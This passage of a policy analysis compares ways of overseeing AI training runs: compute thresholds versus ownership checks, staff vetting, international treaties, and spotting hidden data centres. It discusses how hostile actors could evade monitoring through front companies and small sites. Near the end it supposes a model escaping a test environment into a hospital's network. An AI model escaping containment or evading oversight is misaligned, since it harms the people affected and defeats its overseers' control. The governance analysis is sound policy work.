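Lawmakers can combine the two triggers in three ways. In a capability-first system, any developer with a large enough training run comes under oversight, and officials then look more closely at some developers because of who owns or controls them. DNA companies do something similar when they investigate a customer whose order contains a dangerous sequence. In a nationality-first system, a developer comes under oversight if it is foreign-owned, and the size of its run determines how much officials learn. The 2024 cloud customer proposal worked this way, as do nuclear safeguards, though with countries in place of companies. In an either-or system, a developer comes under oversight if it is foreign or its run is large.

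### Two customers with the same training run

Suppose two customers each rent 30,000 H100 chips from the same American cloud company for 100 days, enough for just over 10^26 operations. One is a start-up in Ohio with only American owners. The other is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm from the earlier examples. Both want a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

In a capability-first system, the cloud company tells officials about both training runs before they start, including the number of chips, the expected operations and the dates. Officials then ask both customers who owns them. They might be able to check the Ohio customer's answer in an afternoon. The Singapore customer has a parent company in China, so officials also ask whether the parent does military work, who in China can demand a copy of the model, and where the weights will go after training. Officials could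 require the customer to keep the weights on American servers until someone has tested the model.

In a nationality-first system, the cloud company checks who owns the Ohio start-up, finds only Americans and doesn't report the training run to officials. If the model later breaks into somebody's network, officials will find out about it from the start-up or the victim.

In an either-or system, officials hear about both runs. They also hear about many small foreign ones, such as a German university's.

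| System | Ohio start-up | Singapore subsidiary | German university, small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | Owners, size and dates | Owners, size and dates, then the parent's government ties and plans for the weights | Nothing |
| Nationality-first | Nothing | Much the same as above | Owners only |
| Either-or | Owners, size and dates | Much the same as above | Owners, size and dates |

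The workloads can be compared using the hypothetical country with 100 training runs, of which 30 were foreign, 20 were large and ten were dangerous. Suppose that six of the large runs were foreign, and so was one of the two small dangerous runs. A capability-first system would open 20 files, eight of them on dangerous runs. A nationality-first system would open 30 files, three of them on dangerous runs, but would require a full report on only the six large runs, two of which were dangerous. An either-or system would open 44 files and find nine dangerous runs, more than doubling the work of the capability-first system to find one more. The extra work could be worthwhile if that run belonged to a hostile army, but probably not if it belonged to a careless student.

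*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a capability-first check for cloud customers. Anyone who wanted more than a set amount of computing power would have to prove their identity and document their project. The cloud company would check their name against American and United Nations sanctions lists, and refuse anyone it could not verify. To show that governments can enforce such checks, the paper cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. The case also shows that a large, closely regulated company may neglect the checks.

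### Vetting staff by what they can reach

A laboratory can use the same combination for its own employees. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have long employed foreigners under technology control plans, which set out in writing who may use controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

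Just Security argues that AI laboratories should adapt these plans. An aircraft maker can record who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that is not in any file. A laboratory would therefore need to record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs.

Under this proposal, the depth of vetting depends on what an employee can reach:

| Access | Check |
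|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and watchlists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing models for weapons or hacking abilities | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Copying raw model weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and background check, with continuous vetting afterwards |

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American arms-export rules. It lets certain employers give access to foreign staff who hold a security clearance from the host government or pass a screening. The employer looks for regular travel to the countries of concern, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and any other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests using the US government's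 security clearance guidelines, which also cover financial trouble and loyalty to another country.

Under this scheme, a Canadian who can copy the weights would get a longer check than one who writes billing software. An American with the same access to the weights should get the longer check too, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever took it. The deemed export rule doesn't require checks on Americans, so a laboratory that vets only to satisfy export law could leave its American staff unchecked.

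Companies are poorly placed to look for spies because they cannot see intelligence files. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The agencies may help vet staff, share threat information, join in attempts to break a model's defences, and improve data centre security. Companies can decline, and the agencies can choose which kinds of help to offer. A week later the Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach when it sent Anthropic the order that shut out all its foreign staff.

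### Objections to graded vetting

Vetting takes time and money. If a job involves controlled technology and no exemption applies, the laboratory must apply for a separate licence for each foreign employee and include a CV, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. A control plan limits the expense by restricting such work to a few roles, which is easier for a company with 3,000 staff than for a start-up where five people share all the work.

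Privacy law is another obstacle. Employers in California that commission certain outside background reports must tell the candidate what the investigation covers, get written permission and provide a copy on request. Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a suspected agent should not be able to read the assessment. If a federal agency did the check, it could withhold the evidence and send the laboratory only a recommendation. That would protect the agency's sources, but an innocent engineer could lose a job because of a file that neither the engineer nor the employer has seen. The engineer should at least be able to appeal to someone who can read the file.

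Graded vetting also treats nationalities differently. Export law has exemptions that let citizens of partner countries see some controlled technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exemption covers Chinese citizens. The arms rules go further, with a policy of refusing licences for them. A laboratory can't always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the arms rules, so it may have to exclude Chinese employees from tests meant to draw out weapons information. This matters more in AI than in most industries because, according to the research group MacroPolo, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had done their first degree in China.

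The contacts test can also become a nationality test in practice. A Chinese-born engineer who calls her parents in China every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, and one who visits them each year travels regularly to China. If a laboratory treats either fact as disqualifying, it will exclude most Chinese immigrants without mentioning nationality. To avoid this, an interviewer would have to ask who the engineer's contacts are and whether any of them could pressure her.

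Some insiders will pass any check. The earlier example had about four spies among 10,000 researchers. If 200 of the researchers can copy the weights, and spies are no more likely than anyone else to be in that group, the expected number of spies in it is 0.08. Vetting that catches half of the spies reduces this to 0.04. Cutting the group to 50 people, without vetting, reduces it to 0.02. Real spies would try to get into the group, so these figures are too low, but a laboratory can probably gain more by limiting who can copy the weights than by investigating everyone who can.

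### Treaty proposals

Several groups have proposed treaties that would ban the largest training runs everywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements, four of which specify a compute threshold. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The loosest bans are in *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

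| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a milder treaty, in which passing a compute threshold leads to oversight instead of a ban.

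The bans differ by a factor of a thousand partly because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which is far more intrusive than any compute threshold.

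A ban at 10^24 operations would cover many models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a new model of that size would be illegal under their treaty and legal under the other three. A new version of the biology model Evo 2 would also be illegal unless it got an exemption, which the treaty allows for medical technology and other work that its officials judge safe. Anyone could keep using published models, but the treaty would separately limit further training to 10^23 operations. That limit would at least address cases like GLM-5.3, which improved so much without a new base model.

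### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that uses membership to decide who gets chips and conduct to decide who faces force. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to anyone else. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members could face these measures too, and staying out of the treaty would not by itself provoke them.

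In an essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services from states that stay out of an agreement, and offering supervised use of members' chips as a reward for joining. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still acquired nuclear weapons. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the same website, would still let non-members rent monitored chips inside member countries, though it mentions banning this as a possible further step. Allowing rental seems better than banning it, because inspectors can see what happens on those chips.

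Leaving the agreement would be harder than leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea quit with little more than a letter. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. If it refused, members would have to back down or use force. Iran shows a risk of using force. Inspectors lost track of its uranium after the bombing, and model weights are much easier to move.

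Al Ramiah and colleagues would have export officials classify each outside buyer and limit how many chips it could have, according to who it was, what it wanted them for and how many it had already sought. A hospital in a country outside the treaty could presumably still buy a few. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both call for agreements between governments, but Koopmanschap and Barten list no chip export controls in either. If that is right, those two plans give governments less leverage over a country that refuses to sign.

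### Chips in exchange for inspection

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency found that they regulated frontier training properly and accepted its safeguards. A country that failed this review could try again. The agreement would include no general ban on large training runs. Governments could apply the same bargain at home by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

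This lets a country partly change how it is treated because of its nationality. The AI Diffusion Rule put Poland in the middle tier whatever it did, but under Belfield's agreement Poland could get out by passing an inspection. The threat of losing access to chips would also stay strong for years, since chips go out of date quickly and a country can't rely on a stockpile.

Belfield discusses three objections:

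- **Smuggling.** Restrictions give people a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Belfield replies that existing export controls already do this, and that most assessments (as of 2024) found little smuggling. The $2.5 billion server case makes that second claim look too optimistic.
- **Unfairness.** Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divides the world into those who may have advanced AI and those who may not. A published test that any country can pass would answer part of this complaint.
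- **China.** Beijing might see the agreement as another attempt to hold it back. Belfield's reply is that current controls simply cut China off, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

Another problem is who could enforce the bargain. Nearly all the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries could withhold chips from Brazil, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands cutting off the United States for failing an inspection. The United States would therefore be the hardest country to discipline, just as the nuclear-weapon states are under nuclear safeguards.

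Denying access may also just move the work elsewhere. Gomes argues that people who can't get AI through legal channels turn to smugglers, offshore providers and private computers, where nobody can audit them. Gomes expects more of them to stay visible if governments offer an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud servers. That supports offering a generous reward for joining as well as a severe penalty for refusing.

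### A hostile state's small project

Capability-first systems are weakest against a hostile government with a small project. Suppose a foreign weapons laboratory sets up a front company and rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia for two months to train a model that designs viruses. The run takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the usual American threshold, so officials aren't notified. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data would technically cover the run, but the cloud company can't normally see the data, and the laboratory would lie about it.

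A nationality-first system does better here if the ownership check works. But a government's weapons laboratory can afford a convincing front company, so the check may fail in this case. The check still seems worth having because the harm could be so great.

Lawmakers could add nationality to a capability-first system as a narrow exception. Even a small run would come under oversight if one of a few hostile governments controlled the organisation behind it. In the example of 100 runs, suppose five of the 24 small foreign runs belonged to such organisations, including the dangerous one. Officials would open 25 files, compared with 44 under the either-or system, and find the same nine dangerous runs. The American rule on chips rented abroad is similar in that it applies to Chinese customers from about 760 H100s.

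Neither order helps officials much if the laboratory uses its own computers at home. They would have to find the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly that gets harder as sites shrink. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. A thousand need only chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

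The next table combines those findings with the time each site would need to reach the thresholds of the proposed bans if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

| Hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | Very low |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Low |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Good, unless someone disguises it |
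| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | High, even if someone tries to hide it |

A ban at 10^27 is therefore much easier to police than one at 10^24, because anyone who wants to break it within a year needs a huge site. But it also permits far more dangerous models. Enough chips are missing to be a concern. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would still be missing after a more thorough search.

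For these sites, nationality is more useful for deciding where to spy than for deciding who must file a report. Memorandum 11 directs intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI that threatens American security and sets no minimum size. Satellites may miss a small site, but a defector or an intercepted message could reveal it.

### An accident at home

Considering nationality first can also leave officials unprepared for an accident at an American company. Suppose the Ohio start-up's model escapes from a badly configured test and gets into a hospital's network. Officials would have no record of the model, no contact at the company and no legal right to see its logs. Several American companies had accidents of this general kind in 2026.

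In a capability-first system, officials would already know who trained the model, when, and on whose servers. They might not have prevented the accident, since reporting the training run wouldn't have fixed the faulty test. But they could reach the right engineers within hours, and they could have required the company to isolate its tests from the internet.

Lawmakers could fix the nationality-first system by requiring large domestic developers to report as well. Biden's Executive Order 14110 did this, which brought it close to a capability-first system.

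A capability-first system is easier to repair than a nationality-first one. It needs a short list of hostile governments, which officials can write in advance. A nationality-first system has to add every large domestic developer, because officials can't predict which American companies will have accidents. Even then, it would miss an American start-up that trained a small model on virus data. A capability-first system would also miss the start-up unless its threshold for biological models was low enough and someone checked the data.
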